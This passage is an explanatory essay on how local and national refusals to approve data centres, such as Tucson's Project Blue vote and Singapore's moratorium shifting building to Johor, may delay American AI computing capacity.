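In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously refused to annex the site of Project Blue, a large data centre. The vote steered the project but did not stop it, as the developer continued on county land outside the city and changed the design to use much less water. Restrictions can also shift construction between countries. When Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019, many companies built across the border in the Malaysian state of Johor, which grew from a minor location into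 one of Asia's largest data centre markets. Johor also had cheap land and power, so it would have gained some of this business anyway, but the case looks much like that of the ports of Tilbury and Felixstowe.

Data Center Watch, a project of the security firm 10a Labs, counted $64 billion of American data centre projects that local opposition had blocked ($18 billion) or delayed ($46 billion) by March 2025. These totals don't measure how much building the country lost, because a company that gave up on one site may have built the same capacity at another. A better test would compare the total capacity each company opened, and when, with what it had planned before the refusals.

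The effect of refusals on total computing capacity depends on which input is scarcest. If developers are waiting for transformers, gas turbines or chips, losing a site delays them little, because the equipment can go somewhere else when it arrives. If approved sites with enough electricity are scarcest, each refusal delays some capacity until the developer finds another site, applies for permits and secures a grid connection. Since a large data centre takes years to plan and build, the votes of 2026 would mostly affect the computing power available near the end of the decade.

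Even a shortage of sites might delay AI only slightly. If refusals left developers with a tenth less computing power than planned, the delay would be about three weeks by the formula for chips. It could be longer if the shortage also slowed research. The effect would be much larger if whole states refused, or if Congress imposed a national moratorium, because developers would have to build abroad, where the American government would find it harder to inspect sites and the host country might care less about safety.
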